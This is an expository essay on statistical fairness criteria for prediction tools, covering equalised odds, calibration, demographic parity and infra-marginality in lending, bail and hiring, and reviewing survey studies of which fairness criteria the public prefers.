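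"We're all equal" has two meanings. It can mean that the groups really are equal and the records are wrong, or that the groups differ for reasons outside people's control, so the decision should ignore the difference. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same, but the two meanings have different consequences for a lender. If bank staff gave only group B extra time to pay, the records exaggerate the risk in group A, and more of its members can repay than the lender thinks. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that a lender that underestimates a group's scores lends too little to that group, so criteria that raise the group's acceptance rate can help its members in more circumstances than if the scores were accurate. But if low pay really will make people default, the lender loses money on the extra loans and the borrowers are left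 with debts they can't repay.

People can also agree on what caused a gap but disagree on who should remedy it. *Judgements of responsibility for inequality* (2026), a review of psychological research, separates judgments about who contributed to an inequality from judgments about who ought to remedy it. Someone who blames employers for the pay gap may or may not think a bank should make up for it.

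### What equality of opportunity requires

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) states the moral assumptions behind the criteria more exactly. It starts from *equality of opportunity*, the ideal that people's prospects should depend on things they are accountable for and not on circumstances such as race or family background. One weak version of this ideal, the libertarian one, lets the lender use any data, including race, which fits the entitlement principle. Another, "careers open to talents", only requires the lender to ignore protected traits, so it amounts to fairness through unawareness.

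For the stronger versions, Heidari and colleagues compare the benefit a person receives, a, with the benefit that person deserves, d. The difference is the person's advantage:

u = a − d

In the version traced to the philosopher John Rawls, opportunity is equal if people who deserve the same have the same chance of each value of u, regardless of their group.

Suppose a is 1 for people who get a loan and 0 for people who don't. Suppose also that people who would repay deserve a loan (d = 1) and people who would default don't (d = 0). Then u = a − d is −1 for creditworthy people whom the lender refuses, 1 for future defaulters whom it accepts, and 0 for everyone else. To give both groups the same prospects, the lender must refuse the same share of creditworthy people in each group and accept the same share of future defaulters. This criterion is called equalised odds. The lender's tool fails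 it because the tool refuses 20% of the creditworthy people in group A and 5% of those in group B.

Other assumptions about a and d produce other criteria. If everyone deserves a loan equally, d is the same for everyone and the condition becomes demographic parity. It becomes equal accuracy if everyone deserves the same and every error counts as the same benefit. The assumption about errors is hard to defend, because getting a loan and then defaulting is very different from being refused a loan one would have repaid.

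#### Comparing people by rank

Heidari and colleagues derive sufficiency from a different version of equality of opportunity, based on the work of the economist John Roemer. Roemer compares people by their rank within their own group. In their example, one group contains Alice, who has five years of education, and Anna, who has three. The other contains Ben, who has seven, and Bob, who has five. The Rawlsian version gives Alice the same job prospects as Bob because they have the same education. Roemer's version gives her the same prospects as Ben because each is the most educated in their group.

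Deriving sufficiency requires assuming that people deserve what the model predicts and that the benefit they receive is the outcome itself. Drink-driving law reflects the first assumption, since it punishes drivers for the risk they take whether or not they crash. Both assumptions hold in an example where students in an online course see a prediction of whether they will pass an oral exam, and anyone who fails must wait a year to retake it. The prediction is based on how they studied and has no value in itself, so a prediction of "pass" should be equally reliable for every group.

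Neither assumption suits lending, because the refusal itself does the harm, and an applicant whose score is bad because of her neighbourhood has done nothing to deserve it. The derivation also treats everyone with the same prediction as having the same rank within their group. If a tool flags the riskiest half of group A and the riskiest fifth of group B, it flags a person who is riskier than 70% of their own group if they are in group A but not if they are in group B.

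Heidari and colleagues think their account makes the impossibility theorems less troubling. Equalised odds and sufficiency assume different things about what people deserve, and usually at most one of those assumptions is acceptable in a given case, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria. This helps a lender that knows which assumption it accepts, but it won't settle an argument between people who accept different ones.

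They also propose maximising the average benefit of the worst-off group while limiting prediction error, which comes closer to the need principle. In a test on American crime data, a method that quickly removed the gaps in errors between groups did very badly by this standard. The researchers invented the benefit values for illustration, so the test only shows that a method can equalise errors between groups and still serve the worst-off group poorly.

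### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven proposed criteria that could be necessary for fairness. Hedden uses a case in which the prediction seems perfectly fair. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

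Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 10 / 20 = 50% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
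| Share predicted heads | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 / 10 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated, but they violate the other ten criteria, even though the base rates are equal. Room B has more errors because its coins are closer to 50/50, so they are harder to predict. Nobody can complain about being in room B, since the same coin would have received the same score in room A.

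The example doesn't rule out calibration as a necessary condition for fairness, but it doesn't show that calibration is one either. Hedden argues separately that it is necessary, because if the same score meant different risks in different groups, this would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden also accepts that violations of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. The claim covers only predictions, not what people do with them. If a fair prediction has unfair effects, the remedy may be to change something other than the prediction, just as a city might combine a congestion charge with a tax cut for low earners instead of dropping the charge.

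#### The reply that people are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that the probability of heads on a coin's label describes that coin alone. Models like COMPAS estimate a defendant's risk from what similar people did, because, unlike tossing a coin, no one can release the same defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends.

Viganò and colleagues think it matters morally whether a prediction about someone is based on her own data or on other people's. For example, one car insurer might set a driver's premium from her own driving record, while another sets it from the accidents of people her age. The second insurer charges her for what others did. Several philosophers hold that we should treat people as individuals unless we have a good enough reason not to, so predictions from other people's data need a justification. Viganò and colleagues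 suggest that this justification may succeed only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that equalised odds might be what makes it proportionate. Hedden's coin example can't rule this out, because its predictions aren't based on other people's data.

One objection, from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, is that individual evidence also depends on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues answer that a generalisation from someone's own past doesn't involve anyone else.

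Hedden's version without coins poses a more serious difficulty. In it, a calibrated model predicts loan defaults from any set of features, and the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms. The model's error rates may differ between the rooms, but it doesn't treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room. This holds even if the model learned from data on thousands of other people, so the distinction between the two kinds of data doesn't explain what is special about the example.

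A stronger objection is that the rooms are assigned at random. Race and sex affect people's schooling, pay and treatment by the police, while a randomly assigned room has no such effects. Hedden acknowledges this difference and replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. A counterexample does show that the criterion isn't necessary in every case, but it leaves open whether equal error rates are necessary between groups with a history of unequal treatment, which are the groups people worry about.

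### One threshold and unequal errors

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply a similar idea to real decisions. They argue that it is often best to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then hold everyone to the same threshold. The threshold depends on the costs. If r is the risk that a defendant will commit a crime, b the value of preventing it and c the cost of detention, a judge should detain the defendant when r × b ≥ c, or

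r ≥ c / b

If preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs, the threshold is 50%.

Even with perfect estimates and one threshold, error rates usually differ between groups. Suppose the lender knows the following about its applicants:

| Risk of default | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 400 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 30% | 400 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 800 |

The base rates are still 50% and 20%. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 60%, it refuses 400 people in group A, of whom 120 would repay, and 100 people in group B, of whom 30 would repay. Although the lender gives the same answer to any two applicants with the same risk, the false positive rate is 120/500, or 24%, in group A and 30/800, or about 4%, in group B.

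Now suppose the lender discriminates against group B by also refusing its members whose risk is 50%. Group B's false positive rate rises to 80/800, or 10%, which is still far below group A's. An auditor who looked only at this rate would conclude the lender was mistreating group A.

Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Discrimination shows up at the margin, in how the lender treats people near the threshold, but error rates also depend on people further from it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which police search blue drivers once suspicion reaches 25%, but red drivers only once it reaches 30%. Yet the usual tests, which compare how often police search each group and how often the searches succeed, both suggest discrimination against the red drivers.

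Forcing the rates to match can do harm. To raise group B's false positive rate to 24%, the lender would have to refuse everyone in the group with a risk of 50% or more and about 124 people with a risk of only 10%, but it would lend to 600 people in group A with risks of 30% or 50%. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar calculation for violent crime in Broward County. If the right threshold for detention is 25%, the best way to equalise false positive rates is to use thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. They consider the first too strict and the second too lenient, and add that the leniency would mostly harm black communities, since victims of violent crime usually know the offender.

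They also found that false positive rates can be equalized by making risk scores less informative. They made black defendants' scores less precise by merging low-risk and high-risk people until the group's false positive rate fell to match that of white defendants. A black defendant who would reoffend then had only a 57% chance of scoring higher than one who wouldn't, down from 76% and close to the 50% expected from random scores. Which defendants scored above the threshold therefore depended largely on chance.

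This is a strong argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of unfairness. But it depends on risk estimates being accurate and on mistakes being equally harmful to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that either assumption can fail, for example if detention does more damage in one community than another.

A lender also has some control over how much it knows. With better records, it might find that of the 200 people in group A with an estimated risk of 50%, 100 have a risk of 10% and 100 have a risk of 90%. So infra-marginality can produce a gap in error rates without unfair treatment, but a particular gap may still exist because the lender didn't bother to find out more.

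### Error rates as a warning sign

The law professor Deborah Hellman takes a position between these views. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that calibration is a poor measure of fairness because it concerns what to believe about a person, while questions of fairness usually concern how to act. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. An unequal ratio isn't itself unfair, but it is a reason to suspect unfairness, because someone may be weighing the two kinds of mistake differently for different groups.

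The result depends on whether one calculates the ratio from the number of mistakes or from their rates. The lender's original tool makes 100 mistakes of each kind in group A and 40 of each kind in group B, so the ratio by number is 1 in both groups. Hedden defines the criterion with rates, which gives 20%/20%, or 1, in group A and 5%/20%, or 0.25, in group B. Infra-marginality affects this measure too. In the example with a single threshold of 60%, the lender weighs mistakes identically in both groups, but it makes 120 false positives and 220 false negatives in group A, compared with 30 and 130 in group B. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, and Hellman claims only that.

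Belief and action are also less separate than Hellman suggests, because what a score means affects what people do with it. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, consider a decision-maker who sees both a person's group and a tool's output. They prove that if the tool has equal error rates across groups, a rational decision-maker will sometimes do better by treating the groups differently, unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction can be perfect. If the lender equalises both error rates at 20%, 80% of flagged applicants in group A default, compared with 50% in group B. A loan officer who notices this has a reason to overrule refusals in group B but not in group A.

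### A hiring committee with no apparent bias

Lippert-Rasmussen agrees with Hellman that calibration isn't the test of fairness, and argues for this with a hiring example. Five hundred men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

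| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share qualified among people judged qualified | 162 / 194 = 84% | 18 / 66 = 27% |

The error rates are equal, but a woman judged "qualified" is much less likely to be qualified than a man who gets the same verdict. Researchers who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and most people would probably agree that the committee is fair.

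Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims can't all be true:

- Unequal meaning is not an unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.
- Unequal meaning is an unfair bias in sentencing.

He rejects the third. He considers several ways to distinguish the two settings, for example that a court harms people while an employer benefits them, or that a court is part of the state, but he finds none of them convincing.

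He also argues that a well-known defence of calibration can be used against it. The philosopher Robert Long argues that a black defendant can't complain about unequal false positive rates, because COMPAS would have given him the same score if he had been white and otherwise identical. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man in the hiring example would have had the same 10% chance of passing as an unqualified woman, so Long's argument, if it works, also rules out the man's complaint.

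The example is less damaging to Hedden than it first appears. The committee gives yes-or-no verdicts, whereas calibration applies to scores, and Hedden already accepts that the predictive value of such verdicts can differ between groups without unfairness. To produce calibrated scores, this committee would have to take sex into account and tell a woman that her excellent interview counts for less than a man's because so few female applicants are qualified. Hedden notes that calibration can conflict with ignoring group membership, and would be inclined to take group membership into account. Many people would rather ignore it in hiring, above all for the sake of the 20 qualified women. The disagreement is about when it is acceptable to use a person's group as evidence about her, and calibration can't settle that because requiring it here already means accepting such evidence.

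### Questions for a particular case

None of these arguments picks out one criterion for every decision. They do suggest what to ask before choosing one:

1. What does a flag do to the person, and who pays for each kind of mistake?
2. Does the recorded outcome measure what matters?
3. Why do the base rates differ, and whose job is it to do something about that?
4. Can everyone who qualifies get what they need, or do people compete for limited places?

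In lending, a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a default harms both the lender and the borrower. If the records are sound and the difference in recorded risk between groups reflects a real difference in ability to repay, calibrated scores with a single threshold seem the best starting point. The lender should still compare estimated refusal rates among people who would repay, because a large gap may mean that it knows too little about one group. If the records exaggerate one group's risk, the lender should correct them. If it can't, equal refusal rates are easier to justify. A public fund meant to offset unequal pay could reasonably choose demographic parity, provided it plans for the extra defaults and doesn't leave borrowers to bear the harm alone.

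Bail is harder because the outcome is difficult to measure. A racial gap in crime data can come from differences in how the police enforce the law or in how often people commit crimes (Mayson, 2019). To the extent that enforcement explains the gap, it distorts both scores and error rates based on arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this distortion. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences.

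Choosing a criterion is simpler for sex than for race. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who ignores sex will detain some women while releasing riskier men. The principle of equal meaning of evidence is a good guide in that case. Since a mistake can put someone in jail, defendants also need a real chance to contest their scores, which no criterion in the table provides.

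Medical screening raises fewer conflicts than college admissions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the 2018 paper, uses the example of a blood test for diabetes. In principle every patient could have the test, so testing one person doesn't prevent another from being tested. College places are limited, and people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. For diabetes, Corbett-Davies and colleagues can judge a policy by adding up its value to each patient, which favours offering the test to everyone above the same level of risk. Demographic parity would mean testing more low-risk people in one group or fewer high-risk people in another.

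Heidari and colleagues use a clinical examination as an example of demographic parity, but they require that patients with the disease have the same chance of an examination whatever their race, which is a condition on error rates. This is sensible to check, because the patients with the disease are the ones who need the examination. If a clinic misses many more cases in one group, its threshold may be sound, but it should find out whether its records for that group are less complete, for instance because those patients see a doctor less often.

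## Asking people which criterion they find fair

When moral arguments don't rule out all but one criterion, a lender can ask the people its tool affects which one they find fair. Researchers have surveyed thousands of members of the public, usually by describing two or more hypothetical tools and asking which is better or fairer. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in how they asked.

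### Ten defendants and two algorithms

Few people could pick a criterion from a list of formulas, so Srivastava and colleagues inferred each person's criterion from a series of simple choices:

1. A participant sees ten hypothetical defendants, marked by race and sex, with what each went on to do and what two algorithms predicted.
2. The participant says which algorithm is more discriminatory, and explains why.
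3. A program updates its estimate of which criterion the participant follows, then picks the next comparison to narrow the options as fast as possible.
4. After at most 20 comparisons, the program reports the criterion that fits best, if any fits well.

Suppose the program initially treats four criteria as equally likely. Someone who follows demographic parity would pick the first algorithm 70% of the time, and someone who follows any of the other three would pick it 40% of the time. If the participant picks the first algorithm, the probability that they follow demographic parity rises from 25% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.4), or about 37%. Five answers like this in a row would raise it to about 85%.

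Srivastava and colleagues tested whether people's judgments of fairness matched demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or predictive parity. Of 100 Mechanical Turk workers who judged predictions of crime, 80% gave answers that matched demographic parity and 14% gave answers that matched none of the four criteria. Of another 100 who judged predictions of skin cancer, the figures were 73% and 24%. The researchers had predicted that people would want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

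The design probably helped demographic parity win. Both algorithms in every comparison had the same overall accuracy, which kept accuracy from influencing the answers. But when base rates differ, flagging groups at equal rates usually causes extra mistakes, and participants never had to weigh these in their choices.

Ten people are also too few to show error rates properly. If only one person in a group reoffends, the group's false negative rate can only be 0% or 100%. Suppose two groups have five defendants each, and three reoffend in one group and one in the other. An algorithm that makes exactly two mistakes can satisfy demographic parity by flagging two people in each group, but it cannot satisfy equalised odds. Error rates are also harder to see than the number of flags, because working one out means checking each prediction against what the person did.

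False positive rates, the subject of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, weren't among the four candidate criteria. Srivastava and colleagues added them in a follow-up with 50 people per scenario but removed demographic parity, so neither experiment tested the two against each other. In the crime scenario, 32% of participants matched equal false positive rates and half matched none of the criteria. If demographic parity had only been a proxy for equal false positive rates, more people should have switched to them. So people seem to notice who gets flagged, but these results don't show what they would choose for a real court, knowing the consequences.

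Srivastava and colleagues also ran a version that displayed the gap on each criterion. In the crime scenario, the choices of 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity. In the cancer scenario, only nine of 20 did, which is weak support for their claim that the finding holds when people can see the alternatives.

### Dividing a loan

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked about money instead of predictions. In the first of three experiments, 200 Mechanical Turk workers read about a loan officer with $50,000 and two applicants, and learned only how likely each applicant was to repay. The rates were 55% and 50% in one version, and 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20% in the others. Participants judged three ways to divide the money. With rates of 70% and 40%, these were:

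- $50,000 for the better applicant and nothing for the other,
- $25,000 each,
- about $31,800 and $18,200, in proportion to the repayment rates.

Across the experiments, people tended to prefer the proportional split, which is close to Adams's equity formula with the repayment rate as the input. Saxena and colleagues call this "calibrated fairness", an unfortunate name because it is unrelated to calibration within groups.

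The other two experiments added the applicants' race or gender. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants rated giving everything to the better applicant as fairer than an equal split only when the better applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action. All of these results are hard to apply to the choice between group criteria, because two applicants have no group error rates and most lenders either grant a loan or refuse it.

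### Trade-offs in bail and child welfare

Harrison and colleagues wanted participants to face a real conflict between fairness properties. They told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model for bail decisions, and showed each of them two models. The first model was equal across races on one property but unequal on another, and the second model reversed this. The study used four properties, which gave six possible pairs.

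| Property | Equal version | Unequal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% for both races | 79% and 53% |
| Share granted bail | 53% for both races | 65% and 41% |
| False positive rate | 35% for both races | 45% and 24% |
| Race as an input | Not used | Used |

More participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy than the reverse, but, as with every pair, a sizeable minority strongly preferred the less popular option. Some participants may have chosen the model with equal false positive rates because it made fewer mistakes overall. Its accuracies for the two groups were 79% and 53%, which average 66% if the groups are the same size, while the other model was 61% accurate for both groups.

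Participants also distinguished between "unbiased" and "fair". Some rated a model as unbiased because its false positive rates were equal across groups, but still unfair because those rates were high. This distinction is sensible, but comparisons between groups cannot express it. For most pairs of models, participants preferred a human judge to either model, often because a judge can be held accountable and consider each case individually.

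Child welfare agencies use similar models to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in which lay people preferred models that satisfied equalised odds in this setting. Harrison and colleagues didn't offer equalised odds as an option because they thought it was too hard to explain briefly.

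### What people will give up for equal errors

Two larger studies used *conjoint experiments*, in which researchers randomly vary several features of each option and estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers for either bail or lending. Each decision-maker was either an algorithm or a human, who was a judge for bail and a bank manager for lending. For each one, respondents saw the crime or default rate and the false positive rates for white and minority people. In lending, all three rates ranged from 0% to 10%.

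| One percentage point more of | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Default rate | −4.3 points |
| False positive rate for minority applicants | −3.6 points |
| False positive rate for white applicants | −2.6 points |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.8 points |

Bansak and Paulson conclude that people care most about efficiency and least about fairness, and the order was the same in the bail scenario. But respondents still took some account of who bears the mistakes, even though they gave the gap little weight. For example, suppose a bank wrongly refuses 8% of creditworthy minority applicants and 4% of creditworthy white applicants. Based on the figures in the table, moving both rates to 6% would raise its chance of being chosen by 2 × 3.6 − 2 × 2.6 + 4 × 0.8, or 5.2 points. Raising the white rate to 8% would also close the gap, but would lower its chance by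 4 × 2.6 − 4 × 0.8, or 7.2 points.

So these respondents would, on average, support equalising error rates by spreading mistakes more evenly between groups, but oppose doing it only by adding mistakes, as the lender would if it wrongly refused more people in group B.

Respondents described their priorities differently when asked directly. In the lending scenario, 24% said that equal false positive rates mattered most, while 18% said that low ones did. Respondents may have wanted to sound fair, or they may favour fairness only if they don't have to give anything up for it. The survey also didn't display the gap between the two rates, so respondents had to calculate it. People who took longer over the survey, or who had a college degree, gave the gap no more weight than others did. This suggests that the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, but it is unknown whether displaying the gap would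 have changed the responses.

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) showed participants how error rates differed between groups. In the first experiment, 1,975 participants each made 12 choices between two algorithms for lending, insurance and health care. The "equal treatment" algorithm left out protected traits but misclassified one group more often. The "equal impact" algorithm removed this disparity but was less accurate. A second experiment, with 594 participants, covered only lending and replaced abstract percentages with concrete statements, for example that 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women are wrongly denied loans. Participants had to pass a comprehension test first.

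| Accuracy given up | Chose equal impact, first experiment | Chose equal impact, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | Not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | Excluded because of a typing error |

In the second experiment, support for equal impact also rose with the size of the disparity, from 29% when the gap in wrong refusals was 4 points to 73% when it was 20 points. At a 10-point loss, support was 56% in the first experiment and 38% in the second. People in the first experiment may not have understood what the loss meant, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could also explain the drop.

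In the first experiment, Democrats had a 66% chance of choosing equal impact, independents 54% and Republicans 33%. Yet the sizes of the accuracy loss and the disparity influenced choices most in all three groups. Democrats tended to reject equal impact when it lowered accuracy by 20 points, and Republicans were evenly divided when it lowered accuracy by only five. The parties seem to disagree more about how much accuracy to give up for equality than about whether equality has any value.

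However, Mourali and colleagues didn't let participants choose a model that used a protected trait to make fewer mistakes. They present the algorithm that ignores protected traits as the more accurate one, but leaving out a trait can make a score less accurate, as it does for the lender's unflagged applicants.

### Favouring a marginalised group

Lima and colleagues asked about algorithms that deliberately favour one group, whereas most criteria aim at some kind of equality between groups. They recruited 1,193 Americans on the survey site Prolific, about half of whom read about hiring and half about bail. Each participant read about one version of an algorithm. Among people with similar qualifications or criminal records, the algorithm was either more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups, more likely to recommend members of historically privileged groups, or equally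 likely to recommend anyone. A control group read nothing about whom the algorithm tended to recommend.

Participants overall rated the even-handed algorithm above the other two, and people of all political views rated it well. They disagreed about the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. For hiring decisions, liberals rated it about as highly as the even-handed algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the algorithm that favoured the privileged. For bail decisions, the clearest division was by race. White participants rated it as badly as the algorithm that favoured the privileged, while other participants rated it about as highly as the even-handed one.

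Lima and colleagues think people disagree here because they have different views of who is marginalised. Liberals named more groups as marginalised, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. This fits Gray's theory that moral judgment depends on seeing a vulnerable victim, but doesn't prove it, because disliking such algorithms may itself make people reluctant to call anyone marginalised.

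Before describing the algorithm, the researchers told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups. This had no detectable effect on their ratings, so a lender is unlikely to persuade people with a short account of past injustice.

### When people can see a reason for the gap

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, varied what people knew about the source of a disparity. Their participants read about a hospital that wanted one cancer-detection model for two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final models:

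- 88% accurate for both races,
- 83% accurate for both races,
- 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B.

Participants rated equal accuracy as fairer when they saw no figures for the separate models or saw equal ones. When they saw a ten-point difference, they gave the highest average rating to the model that preserved it. This is odd because the model that is 88% accurate for both races is better for race B and no worse for race A. The statistical evidence that participants preferred the unequal model to that one was fairly weak, but they clearly preferred it to the 83% compromise.

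Tong and colleagues suggest that participants took the visible difference as a sign that cancer is harder to detect in one race, and so regarded the gap as legitimate. This is the infra-marginality argument in an intuitive form. The effect of training data supports this explanation. When the race with better results also had 3 or 20 times as much data, participants no longer clearly favoured keeping the gap, presumably because the hospital could have caused it by collecting too little data on the other race. Alternatively, participants may have anchored on the first numbers they saw, or doubted that a combined model could do so much better for race B.

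Of 380 people who started the survey, Tong and colleagues kept 85 who finished it and passed checks on speed and consistency. Most of this small sample had some technical background, so their answers show how people who build models might reason about a gap, and patients could well see it differently.

### Why the answers disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Calling an algorithm "more discriminatory" encourages people to look for unequal treatment, whereas asking which bank manager should make decisions encourages them to think about results. People favored demographic parity when they compared pictures of ten defendants and low default rates when they chose between decision-makers, and the same person could have both preferences.

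People may also not understand the options. Researchers can exclude those who fail a comprehension test, but the stricter the test, the less the remaining sample resembles the public. If researchers simplify the options instead, the criteria that are easiest to explain get most of the attention.

Preferences for fairness definitions also often depend heavily on context, according to *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, by Haider, Clifton and Yin. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants weighed fairness against the risk that an attacker could learn about the make-up of a model's training data. In a prison scenario, 73% chose the fairer options, and in a job scenario 67% did. For mortgages, 57% chose privacy instead, even though this meant accepting a moderate or strong bias towards one group. A lender that relied on surveys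 about prisons could badly overestimate how much privacy its customers would give up for fairness.

People's beliefs about why groups differ can reverse their answer about which criterion is fair, as they did for Tong and colleagues' participants. Most surveys don't explain why groups differ, so respondents supply their own explanations.

Self-interest also plays a part. In a 2020 experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected ratings more than describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups did. In Mourali and colleagues' first experiment, women were more likely than men to choose equal impact (62% against 49%), and black participants were more likely than white ones (66% against 54%). The women and black participants may have been thinking of their own interests,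 or may have seen more unfairness at first hand. Giving participants a real stake would help to distinguish these explanations, but few of these studies do so.

### Merit and luck again

These results seem more consistent in light of the finding that people accept inequality from performance more readily than inequality from luck. Saxena and colleagues' participants wanted the better applicant to get more. Tong and colleagues' participants tolerated a gap that seemed to reflect the difficulty of the task, but were less sure about one that could reflect poor data collection. In each case, people considered where the difference came from, which group criteria don't take into account.

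Support for proportional loans is harder to reconcile with the finding that Americans accept winner-takes-all rewards even after a narrow win. Perhaps people expect a contest to have a winner but think two loan applicants both have some claim on the money. A lender's threshold treats applicants like contestants, so people might object to it for reasons unrelated to groups.

Mourali and colleagues also measured support for fairness principles with a questionnaire. People who scored high on equality or need were more likely to choose the equal impact algorithm, and people who scored high on merit or entitlement were less likely to. The result for merit is surprising because the equal impact algorithm in the second experiment wrongly refused the same share of qualified men and qualified women, which is the criterion closest to the merit principle.

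They may have thought that accuracy rewards merit, since an inaccurate model refuses good applicants and accepts bad ones. Or "equal impact" may have sounded to them like a quota. Either way, a lender has to ask borrowers which criterion they will accept, because it can't deduce this from their principles.

### Whether the majority should decide

Srivastava and colleagues argue that because predictions affect people's lives, the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's own idea of fairness in the setting where the predictions are used. There is a good case for this, since choosing a criterion means deciding how much weight to give different people's losses, and the people who bear those losses should have a say. People may also refuse to cooperate with a system they consider unjust.

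Cooper objected that an average of conflicting views may match no one's view. The people harmed by an algorithm's mistakes may also be outnumbered. About two thirds of Lima and colleagues' participants were white. If the participants had voted on whether a bail algorithm should favour marginalised groups, white participants' low opinion of the idea could have outweighed the more favourable views of the others, including members of the groups it was meant to help. The size of a majority doesn't show that its view is right, although it may be.

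A survey of crowd workers lacks the safeguards that usually accompany majority votes in democracies, such as prior public debate, rights that protect minorities, and representatives whom voters can remove. This weakens the defence that democracies routinely settle moral disagreements by majority vote. The answer also depends so much on the wording that whoever writes the survey has a large influence on what the majority appears to want. A company that hoped to avoid equalising error rates could commission a study like Bansak and Paulson's, and its critics one like Srivastava's.

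Several of these researchers claim less for their results. Saxena and colleagues describe public attitudes as useful input to a conversation between technologists and ethicists. Bansak and Paulson warn that even if the public gives fairness little weight, policymakers still have to consider its moral and legal implications. This view seems better, because surveys are good evidence of how much accuracy people would trade for a smaller gap, or which mistakes they resent most, but poor evidence that a minority's complaint can be ignored.

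### Better ways to ask

Some methods avoid asking people to choose between criteria. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) uses three questionnaires. Participants say which traits a decision may depend on, which of two people deserves a good prediction more, and which of the two would benefit more from it. The questionnaires measure quantities close to those in Heidari and colleagues' account of equality of opportunity. The researchers then build a criterion from the answers.

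Jung, Kearns and colleagues, in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask people to identify pairs of individuals whom a model should treat alike, and use those judgments as constraints on the model. This lets them apply individual fairness without first defining a distance between every two people. The method suits people who can recognise an unfair decision but couldn't state a rule.

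Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, let participants set the risk thresholds and watch several fairness measures change. If the example were the lender who applied one threshold of 60% to applicants with known risks of default, a participant who lowered group B's threshold to 45% would see that group's false positive rate rise from about 4% to 10%, closer to group A's 24%. The tool could also show that the lower threshold means refusing another 100 people, half of whom would have repaid. The participant could then decide whether the smaller gap justified the extra refusals.

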